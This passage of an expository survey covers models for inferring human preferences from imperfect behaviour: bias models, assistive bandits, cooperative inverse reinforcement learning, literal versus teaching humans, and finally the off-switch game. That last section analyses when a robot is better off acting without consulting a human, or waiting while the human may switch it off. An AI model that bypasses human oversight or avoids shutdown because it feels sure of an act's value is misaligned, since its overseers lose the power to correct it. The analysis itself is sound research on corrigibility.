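| Discounting | Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead |

A fair coin toss for a reward of 2 or −2 is worth 0 on average. An optimist with ω = 1 acts as if the good outcome had a probability of 98 per cent, values the toss at 1.93, and prefers it to a sure reward of 0.5. A learner that assumes accurate beliefs would have to infer that this person enjoys gambling.

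To invert such a model, the learner runs the altered planning calculation for each candidate θ and then applies Bayes' rule as before. If the learner doesn't know the strength of the error, it repeats the calculation for every combination of θ and strength.

### Temptation

With an ordinary discount factor γ, people are consistent over time. If they would rather wait two minutes longer for a salad than have a doughnut when both are far away, they will still prefer the salad when the doughnut is at hand, because the extra wait multiplies the salad's value by γ² in both cases. Real people are often inconsistent. Psychologists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a delayed reward is worth reward ÷ (1 + delay). This value falls steeply at first and then slowly as the delay grows.

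Suppose someone values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10, and discounts each by dividing its value by one plus the delay in minutes. They are three minutes from the doughnut shop and five minutes from the salad bar. The doughnut is worth 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 and the salad 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67, so they set out for the salad. Their route passes the doughnut shop. At its door the delays are 0 and 2 minutes, so the doughnut is worth 6 and the salad 3.33, and they go in.

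A learner that assumes consistent discounting can't explain both choices, because setting out for the salad implies that salad × γ² is more than the doughnut's value, and stopping at the shop implies that it is less. A Boltzmann learner must attribute the conflict to noise. If it uses β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a doughnut value of 6, and treats each moment as a choice between the two meals, its best-fitting value for the salad is about 7 instead of 10, and it gives both choices probabilities close to one half. A learner that assumes optimal choice and records only the daily doughnut purchases infers that the salad is worth at most 7.4 and perhaps nothing.

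A learner with the hyperbolic model can infer more from the same two choices. Setting out for the salad means the salad is worth more than 1.5 doughnuts, and giving in means it is worth less than 3, so its value is between 9 and 18.

The person's choice depends on both the discount formula and whether they foresee the temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who foresee it and people who don't. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, so they take the short route and give in. A sophisticated planner predicts that they would give in on the short route and get a doughnut worth 1.5, so they take a detour around the shop as long as it adds less than about 40 seconds.

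Evans and colleagues wrote these planners as short programs, added uncertainty about what the person believes, and computed a joint posterior over preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of planner. In one test, a simulated walker choosing where to eat went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, reaching the café by a roundabout route that avoided a doughnut shop. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent (give or take 7 points) also thought the walker preferred the café. This suggests that people don't simply count choices when they infer what someone wants, though 54 per cent isn't a clear majority, and agreement with human judges doesn't show that the model was right about the walker.

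The joint posterior can also support more than one explanation of the same behavior. When a noodle shop on the roundabout route was closed, the walker who took that route may have been avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. People who saw this trip gave both explanations, and the model's posterior included both.

### False beliefs about how the world works

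*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) considers people who plan well but are wrong about what their actions do, such as a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. Its human model is the entropy model from the previous section, except that the soft Bellman equations use the transition probabilities the person believes to be correct instead of the true ones.

The learner has to infer those beliefs. In Reddy and colleagues' method, it first watches the person on tasks whose rewards it already knows. It searches for transition probabilities and Q-values that satisfy the soft Bellman equations and make the person's actions as likely as possible. It then holds the beliefs fixed and infers rewards on new tasks. For example, if someone has mixed up the labels on two jars, the learner can ask them for sugar, see which jar they reach for, and account for the mix-up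 when it later infers what they want.

One training task isn't enough, because the learner can explain anything the person does by assuming the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, since the same beliefs must explain the person's actions in all of them.

In a simulated grid world, ordinary entropy-based IRL failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs, while the two-stage method succeeded. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

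Twelve people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The beliefs that best explained their play fit a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues then had a program replace each action with the one whose real effect was closest to what the player seemed to expect. The players landed successfully more often and crashed less, and their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the model captured something about the players' beliefs. The experiment didn't test reward inference, because everyone knew the goal of the game.

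### Limited attention, memory and foresight

More recent models attribute the error to a specific mental limit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans perfectly as if the rest didn't exist. Before setting off, the driver picks a set of objects to attend to, and tends to pick sets that are small and lead to good plans. A personal bias also makes the driver more or less likely to notice a type of object, such as ice. The learner estimates these biases by maximum likelihood, summing the probability of the observed route over every set of objects the driver might have noticed.

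They compared this with IRL on a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars and ice patches, where a car on ice slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. The simulated driver tended to overlook ice, and drove over two patches between the cones about equally often. The IRL learner was given the true rewards and could add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor and two kinds of noise. Its best-fitting model mostly drove over the first patch, avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

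This doesn't rule out every reward function. A reward that can take any value for every action in every state can always reproduce how often the driver takes each action, as the artificial log-probability reward does. But it can't reproduce the correlations between successive choices. This driver decides at the start what to notice, so a driver who ignores the first ice patch may be more likely to ignore the second. A policy that depends only on the car's position can't express this dependence.

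Banerjee and colleagues accurately recovered simulated drivers' biases about ice and cones, but not their bias about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, so their behaviour provides little evidence of it. The method also worked on ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving data per driver. But the drivers were again simulated, and the learner knew their rewards.

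*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does the same for memory. Its simulated person looks at an object in one room and then has to walk to the matching exit. At every step, each remembered sighting has a fixed chance of being forgotten, and the person plans as well as possible given that they forget. When that chance is 40 per cent, they take several looks before leaving. When it is 70 per cent, they forget on the way and go back to check. A learner that ignored forgetting might infer from these return trips that the person liked the room. The paper's learner tracks many hypotheses about the forgetting rate and the person's current memories, and gives more weight to those that predict the next action. Its average error fell by 90 per cent after 45 steps. An assistant that used these estimates didn't intervene when people had good memories, gave reminders to forgetful people,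 and gave directions to those who forgot almost immediately.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) fits a model to recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. The model contains several planners that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps, and a network that sets each planner's weight in each situation. The modelled person can therefore look further ahead on an open road than in front of an approaching car. On episodes held out from training, the model's most probable action matched the person's action 64.7 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 71.8 per cent on the highway, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for a standard IRL method.

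The inferred rewards barely changed, though. The correlation between the foresight model's rewards and the standard model's was about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not much lower than the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Imitation, which infers no rewards, predicted actions better than either model (68.9 and 79.4 per cent). So the gain in prediction is weak evidence that the foresight model is closer to what these people wanted.

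### Errors that repeat

All these models require the designer to name the error. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, assume only that a person's errors persist. The ordinary Boltzmann model draws a fresh random slip for each choice, so someone who has taken the wrong turning ten times is no more likely to take it the eleventh time. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

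P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The person draws one policy at the start and keeps it. Suppose a policy is a fixed probability of taking the correct turn, and all such probabilities are equally plausible before the weighting. Suppose also that β = 1 and that always turning correctly yields a total reward 1 higher than always turning incorrectly. Under this model, the first turn has a 42 per cent chance of being wrong. After ten wrong turns, the eleventh has a 91 per cent chance of being wrong.

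In the cooking game Overcooked, this model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate people, while using far less human data. It is designed to predict and help people whose reward the machine already knows. When the reward is unknown, ten turns that look like mistakes could equally reflect a preference for the other road.

### People who are still learning what they like

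A different kind of systematic error disappears with experience. Someone new to a city orders badly at first because they haven't tried most of the food. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options whose average payoffs they don't know. In each round the person requests an option, a robot decides which one they get, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

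If a person already knows what they like and usually asks for it, the robot can provide whatever they have asked for most often. The same robot can fail permanently with a person who is still learning. For example, a diner may know that their usual dish is worth 0.5, but not that a new dish is worth 1 on 70% of days and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. The diner tries the new dish once, on a day when it is worth 0, and goes back to the usual one. The robot counts requests, so it serves the usual dish forever. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this can happen with any greedy learner, one who always asks for whatever has the best average so far.

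A robot that knows the diner is learning can do better by serving every dish infinitely often, but at an ever lower rate, and otherwise serving the most requested dish. The diner's averages then approach the true ones, the requests come to reflect them, and the share of bad meals goes to zero.

In simulations with five learning strategies, the robot inferred payoffs from the first five requests. When it wrongly assumed that the person already knew the payoffs, its estimate was worse than its prior for three of the five strategies. Over 50 rounds, this assumption usually made the robot's help worse than no help.

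The setting leaves out a great deal. It has only a few options, the person's actions don't affect what they can do later, and simple formulas stand in for people. A neural network found the robot's strategy by trial and error in simulation. This doesn't show how to build such a robot for real people, because nobody can write down how they learn. Researchers have since built little on this work. They usually train a reward model on people's judgements instead, normally without accounting for people who are still making up their minds.

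Abdel Sadek and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, asking what an observer can infer about rewards without intervening. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best option eventually vanishes, the observer can find the best option but learn nothing more about the rewards. The proof uses the example of a person who always picks the first option. This behavior fits both a person who likes all the options equally and a person who likes only the first, so any guess about the rewards will be far off for one of them.

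The result changes if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that improve over time. They still choose worse options occasionally, and the worse an option is, the less often they choose it. The observer can therefore recover the rewards, up to an additive constant, by taking the logarithm of each option's frequency and dividing by β. Early choices distort the frequencies, but their influence fades. The observer must know β and see every option chosen at least once, and the error bound gets worse when some options are rarely chosen.

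### When errors reveal more than good choices

These results suggest that a perfect chooser may be a poor source of information. Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this directly. They generated 20 small random decision problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. In each problem, simulated people with each error from the table acted for up to 30 steps. The learner knew which error each person made and how strong it was, and computed the exact posterior over the reward functions. They scored the learner by its average log loss, which is lower when it gives the true reward function a higher probability.

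With 30 steps of data, the learner did better with a person who made errors than with an optimal person, at some strength of every error except the one for loss aversion and scale. Strong optimism (ω = 3.16) was the most informative, followed by a reversed illusion of control (n = 0.1), where all outcomes seem about equally likely, and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The comparison uses the best strength for each error. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

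An optimal person often behaves the same way regardless of what they want. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge between two others, and the driver had one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Information gained about the reward |
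| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

Guessing among four equally likely reward functions gives a log loss of 1.386, so the learner found out almost nothing from the far-sighted drivers.

Chan, Critch and Dragan also proved that the difference can be as large as possible. An optimal person always picks A over B, whether A is better by 1 or by 5. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 picks B 27 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 0.7 per cent of the time when it is 5, so a learner given their whole policy can calculate the gap. The result concerns the policy itself, and a learner that saw only a finite number of choices could only estimate the gap.

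Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found something similar for people who must decide without knowing the facts. They proved that when a person makes yes-or-no decisions, the way they trade off the two kinds of mistake is easier to identify if the decisions are more uncertain. A doctor who sees only clear cases will treat the sick and send the healthy home, no matter how much worse they think it is to miss an illness than to treat a healthy patient. The doctor's choices in borderline cases show how they weigh these mistakes. The result also holds for some people who don't decide optimally.

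### When the model of the error is wrong

A learner can use this information only if it has the right model. When Chan, Critch and Dragan's learner assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10 for people who made other errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the data and kept its prior. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled error and another. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off, and the Boltzmann learner concludes that the two rewards are about equally good.

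An objection to this whole approach is that each error added to the model brings parameters, such as a discount rate or a degree of optimism, which the designer may also get wrong. The doughnut example shows roughly how much this matters. If hyperbolic discounting has strength k, so that rewards are divided by 1 + k × delay, the limits that the two choices place on the salad's value depend on k. The true values are k = 1 and 10.

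| Assumed k | Lowest value of the salad | Highest value of the salad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 42 |

A learner that assumes k = 0.25 excludes the true value. But with any positive k, the learner ranks the salad above the doughnut. That ranking is enough to choose between them, but not to decide how far out of the way to go for a salad.

Chan, Critch and Dragan's simulations support a similar answer. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of human error but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Some learners that assumed the wrong type also did better, such as one that mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

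The bandit experiments are less reassuring. A robot trained to help a mostly greedy learner also helped people with three other imperfect strategies. But robots trained for any other strategy left the mostly greedy learner worse off than having no robot. The robot trained for people who learn almost perfectly harmed four of the five kinds of learner, including the kind it was trained for. So a robot with a wrong model of how people learn can still do harm, although assuming that the person had nothing left to learn was the worst choice, or close to it, for most kinds of learner.

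Estimating the parameters from behaviour would answer the objection, but the successful attempts also relied on something already known. Reddy and colleagues learned false beliefs from tasks with known rewards. Banerjee and colleagues gave their learner the drivers' rewards, and Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the walker's goal and the way memories fade. Evans and colleagues inferred preferences and errors together, but they considered only a few kinds of error within limited ranges of strength, and they often found several explanations instead of one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also had to fix in advance the set of distances a person might look ahead.

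## Cooperative games that leave the human policy unspecified

All the models so far fix the human policy before the machine plans, and none includes people who change their behaviour to teach the machine. A designer can allow for teaching by solving for the human and machine policies together.

### The assistance game

Later papers usually call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) an assistance game. The definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give lists:

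- the states of the world, the human's actions and the robot's actions
- the probabilities of the next state, given the present state and both actions
- the possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ

The game starts with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the distribution. At each step both see the state, act, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the human's θ. A robot that learns that someone wants coffee therefore tries to get coffee for that person rather than for itself.

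The list doesn't include a human policy. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and each policy can depend on everything its player has seen. An optimal pair maximizes expected total reward, averaged over θ. Because the players share this reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either.

An older model of the same situation includes the human policy. In the hidden-goal Markov decision process of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), an assistant takes turns with a person who has one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The definition includes the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action for each state and goal and "need not be optimal in any sense". The designer has to supply this policy or find a way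 to learn it. The person is then part of the assistant's environment, so they can teach only if the supplied policy already includes teaching. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) also pairs an assistance game with a given human policy, which leaves only the robot's policy to be worked out.

Finding an optimal pair is difficult because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who can't see θ and instructs both players. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human's only private information is θ, so the coordinator needs to keep track only of the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. This is a single-agent problem, but a large one. With three human actions and ten possible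 values of θ, there are 59,049 rules to consider for the human at each step. (A later algorithm avoids the list by computing the human's best action directly.)

### Paperclips and staples

The office-supplies example shows how an optimal pair can differ from IRL. As before, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Paperclips are worth θ and staples are worth 1 − θ, with all values of θ equally likely.

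An expert who ignores the robot has no reason to make one of each unless θ is exactly 0.5, when all three options are equally good. A robot that expects this behaviour therefore repeats the human's choice on a larger scale.

A human who knows how the robot will respond faces a different choice:

| Human makes | Robot then makes | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
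| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making one of each is now best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = 0.49, for example, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's batch is worth 0.02 less and the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

The robot has no reason to change its plan in reply. One of each now implies an average θ of 0.5, so a mixed batch is still best, and two paperclips imply an average of about 0.78, so paperclips are still best. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. Expert demonstration can't be part of an optimal pair here, because the human could do better even if the robot's policy stayed the same. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives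 the two thresholds and concludes that experienced users will probably demonstrate in whatever way teaches the robot fastest.

The gain in this example is small. Averaged over θ, the total reward rises from 69 to about 69.3.

### Instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulated navigation task. A demonstrator steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone, starting from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a known point. The robot estimated the weights using maximum entropy IRL.

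The expert demonstrator maximised reward along the path. The instructive demonstrator chose the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × squared distance between the path's feature totals and the target totals

The target totals are the feature totals that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. The robot infers the weights from feature totals, so a path with the target totals leads it towards the true weights. In one example with two rewarding areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little else from the expert.

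The experiment used 500 random sets of weights for each number of features. Regret is the reward the robot loses by planning with its inferred weights instead of the true ones. The numbers are from Hadfield-Menell's thesis.

| Features | Demonstrator | Regret | Distance between inferred and true rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
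| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With ten features, instruction removed nearly three quarters of the regret, although the inferred rewards were only slightly closer to the true ones.

Both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one knew exactly how the robot made its inferences, so the results don't measure how well people would teach. The robot's human model was also misspecified in the instructive runs, because it still assumed that the demonstrator was only pursuing reward. The robot did better anyway, because the demonstrator departed from that model to help it learn.

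### Does leaving the policy open avoid misspecification?

One might argue for the game as follows:

1. IRL goes wrong because it assumes a particular human policy that people don't follow.
2. The game assumes no human policy.
3. So a robot designed by solving the game is safe from this error.

The paperclip example supports the claim about IRL. The claim about the game is true of its definition, but a robot in use runs one half of a solution, which is a best response to the human policy in the other half. That policy is calculated rather than assumed, but it can still be wrong about what a person will do. In the example, the robot makes 50 paperclips and 50 staples after seeing a person make one of each, because it expects this signal from people who value the two about equally. Someone who wants only staples might make one of each to try out both machines, and would then get 50 useful items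 from the robot instead of 90.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly write that an optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, and that finding such a pair is not the same as solving the game. Their method computes both policies centrally, as if a designer could program the human too, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality".

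There may also be several policy pairs to choose from. Suppose the office robot makes 90 staples after seeing two paperclips, and 90 paperclips after seeing two staples. A human who knows this and has θ = 0.9 should make two staples, for a total of 0.2 + 81 = 81.2, slightly below the 82.8 from the natural convention. The robot's policy is also a best response to a human who follows this reversed convention. But if the human follows the natural convention and the robot follows the reversed one, the total is 1.8 + 9 = 10.8. With the same human, a plain IRL robot would have reached a total of 82.8.

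The reversed code is so odd that no designer would choose it, and it earns slightly less reward. In other games, nothing favours one code over another. Hadfield-Menell constructs a case in which a person demonstrates a task in a place without lava, and the robot must later choose between a place with lava and one without. The person either likes or dislikes lava, and can take any of several equally good paths in the demonstration. If they choose a path at random, the robot learns nothing about lava and has to guess. This is an equilibrium, since neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a better equilibrium, one path means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad". Swapping the two meanings gives an equally good equilibrium, but if the person and the robot use opposite codes, they end up in the wrong place every time.

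### Solving for a human who makes mistakes

A designer can also solve the game for a human who isn't perfectly rational. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, assume a Boltzmann-rational human:

π^H(action | state, robot's belief, robot's action, θ) is proportional to exp(β × Q)

Q is the team's expected total reward, including whatever the robot gains by learning from the action. The human is therefore pedagogic, meaning that they choose actions partly to inform the robot. The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so it is pragmatic, meaning that it interprets actions as attempts to inform it. Each player's behaviour depends on the other's, so the algorithm looks for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent.

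In a simulated kitchen, teams at such a fixed point cooked the right recipe 97 per cent of the time when β = 5, compared with 46 per cent when the human ignored the robot's inferences and the robot used ordinary IRL. These simulated people knew how the robot interpreted them.

The fixed point may not be unique either. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Suppose the right object is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and β = 5. If the robot matches colours, someone who wants the blue object presses blue 99.3 per cent of the time. If the robot swaps colours, they press red just as often. In both cases, the person's behaviour justifies the robot's reading. In a third fixed point, the person presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the obvious pairing, as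 they often do when several conventions are possible, but their method doesn't include this tendency.

So solving the game still requires assumptions about people. The designer has to choose β, the form of the noise and a convention, and has to assume that the person knows how the robot interprets their actions. An IRL designer needs no assumption about what people think the robot is doing, but making one allows the game to represent teaching. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on scaling up assistance games, lists the need to model users accurately among the reasons researchers had tried the approach only in simple settings.

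### Literal and pedagogic people

Even with an agreed convention, a robot may not know whether a particular person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is safer for the robot to assume that the person is teaching or that they are not. A literal human pursues the reward as if no one were learning from them, and a literal robot assumes a literal human. A pedagogic human chooses actions that inform the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic human.

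In their example, a robot knows that it may cross pavement and is learning whether it may also cross grass, which is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If grass is allowed, a literal human picks grass or pavement at random, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, gives grass a one in three chance of being allowed, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, gives it zero chance.

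Suppose a shortcut across the grass earns the robot 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because its expected reward is 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3, or about 0.33. The pedagogic robot stays off the grass. Both take the shortcut after seeing someone on the grass.

| Human | Robot | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
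| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.75 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, with ties possible, in every game where the two players share a payoff. The proof compares neighbouring rows:

- With a pedagogic human, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal robot because it is the best response to that human.
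- With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal human because they have adapted to that robot.
- With a literal human, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic robot because it is the best response to that human.

The result holds as long as the human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would. The human doesn't have to play a best response, so the result covers many kinds of imperfect teacher.

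Treating a literal person as a teacher is therefore at least as bad as treating a teacher as a literal person. The pedagogic robot can still be the better choice. In the grass example, it earns more on average than the literal robot if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

To see what real people do, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that a learner would watch them and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points.

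As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second group, who had a reason to teach. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot with the second group. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot had been clearly better in simulations with ideal pedagogic humans.

Part of the explanation is that some people who were supposed to teach behaved literally. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70 per cent were pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. But with 90 per cent accuracy the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead,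 so real teachers must also differ from the model in some other way.

A model in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions predicted the second group's actions much better than either pure model, but a pedagogic robot that used the mixed model inferred rewards no more accurately.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that better prediction can make inference worse. Three people have values θ1, of whom two do x1 and one does x2. Six people have values θ2, of whom two do x2 and four do x3. One human model matches these frequencies exactly. The other wrongly predicts that people with θ2 usually do x2, and assigns the observed actions a quarter of the probability that the accurate model does. A learner that starts with even odds on θ1 and θ2 stays at even odds after seeing x2 if it uses the accurate model, but gives θ2 a probability of 2/3 if it uses the inaccurate one. Two of the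 three people who did x2 have θ2, so the inaccurate model leads the learner to assign the nine people's true values a higher joint probability, 0.148 compared with 0.125.

But the example depends on the learner's prior. Two thirds of the people in the data have θ2, so the inaccurate model's mistake happens to correct for the learner's even prior. If the learner starts with a 2/3 probability on θ2, the accurate model gives the true values a joint probability of 0.148 and the inaccurate one 0.128. So the example doesn't show that better predictions usually make inference worse.

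### One round of best response

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) defend the pragmatic robot (their name for the pedagogic robot) on different grounds. They argue that it gives people more control over what happens, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, starting from a stack of two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last. A literal person who wants A puts their block at the side, while one who wants B has no preference between the two positions.

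Suppose the robot starts with a 20 per cent probability for A. If the person places a block at the side, the literal robot raises that probability to only one third, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person places a block on top, the robot rules out A and again completes B. A person who wants A therefore can't get it with either move. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. In this example, it prevents A whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third.

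Their algorithm adds one round of reasoning on each side. It assumes that the person imagines a literal robot that follows the Boltzmann formula, and works out the expected reward of each placement. Every correctly placed block earns 1 and every misplaced block costs 1. With β = 1 for the imagined robot, the values are:

| Person wants | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
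| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants A should place their block at the side, and someone who wants B should place it on top. The real robot assumes that people reason this way and are very reliable, so it can tell the two goals apart after one move. Signaling doesn't worsen the team's result, because the team can still finish the intended shape perfectly. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair in any game where every goal has its own signal and no signal worsens the team's result. The running time grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

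The signal can be weak. If the imagined robot never made mistakes, both placements would be equally good for each shape, so the placement would no longer signal which shape the person wants. With β = 10 for the imagined robot, the two placements differ in value by only about 0.0025, and even a person with β = 100 who wants A would place their block at the side just 56 per cent of the time.

The block example also fits Milli and Dragan's ranking. Suppose 20 per cent of people want A and the rest want B. If people know the code, the pragmatic robot always builds the right shape, while the literal robot does so for 80 per cent of people, whether or not they are trying to teach. If people are literal, the pragmatic robot is right only 60 per cent of the time, because half of those who want B put their block at the side and get A. So the pragmatic robot gives people more control only once they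 know the code. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulation, so we don't know whether people would learn the code.

### Learning a convention by playing

A person and an assistant who meet repeatedly could work out a code as they go. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with T rounds, in which θ can change from round to round. In each round the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. The assistant can therefore learn by trial and error what each human action means, without a human model.

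The benchmark for the two players' total reward is the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. There are too many pairs to check one by one. Ten possible values of θ and three actions for each player already give about 1.6 million. In the proposed method, the human's algorithm computes a good pair from the values of θ seen so far and plays the human's policy from that pair. It rarely changes the pair, so the assistant has time to learn the matching response.

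Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that over T rounds the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best pair's total, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, halving the per-round shortfall takes only about four times as many. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

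The guarantee holds only if the human follows the prescribed algorithm, which in effect specifies the human policy again, as a learning rule. The requirement on the assistant is weaker, since it can use any algorithm that adapts quickly enough to change. If the person follows some other rule, such an assistant would still learn to respond well to what they do, but even the best response may have little value if their actions reveal little about θ.

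## Making the human policy a parameter of the algorithm

When an algorithm takes the human policy as an input, its answer can depend heavily on which policy the designer supplies. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a single decision of this kind. A robot is considering an act without knowing what it is worth to the human. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the act and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off.

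Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human chooses wrongly with probability p. A good act then goes ahead with probability 1 − p, which contributes 6 − 6p, and a bad act goes ahead with probability p, which contributes −4p. Waiting is therefore worth 6 − 10p, which is better than acting at once only if p is below 0.4. For a Boltzmann-rational human, p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(10β)), so the robot should wait if β is above about 0.04.

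For any human policy, the robot's incentive to wait is

incentive = average of (probability that the human allows the act × value of the act) − the larger of the act's average value and 0

With a rational human, who allows exactly the good acts, this is never negative. But a robot that is certain about the act gains nothing by waiting for a fallible human. If it is sure that the act is worth 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), which is less than 10 for any p above zero. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

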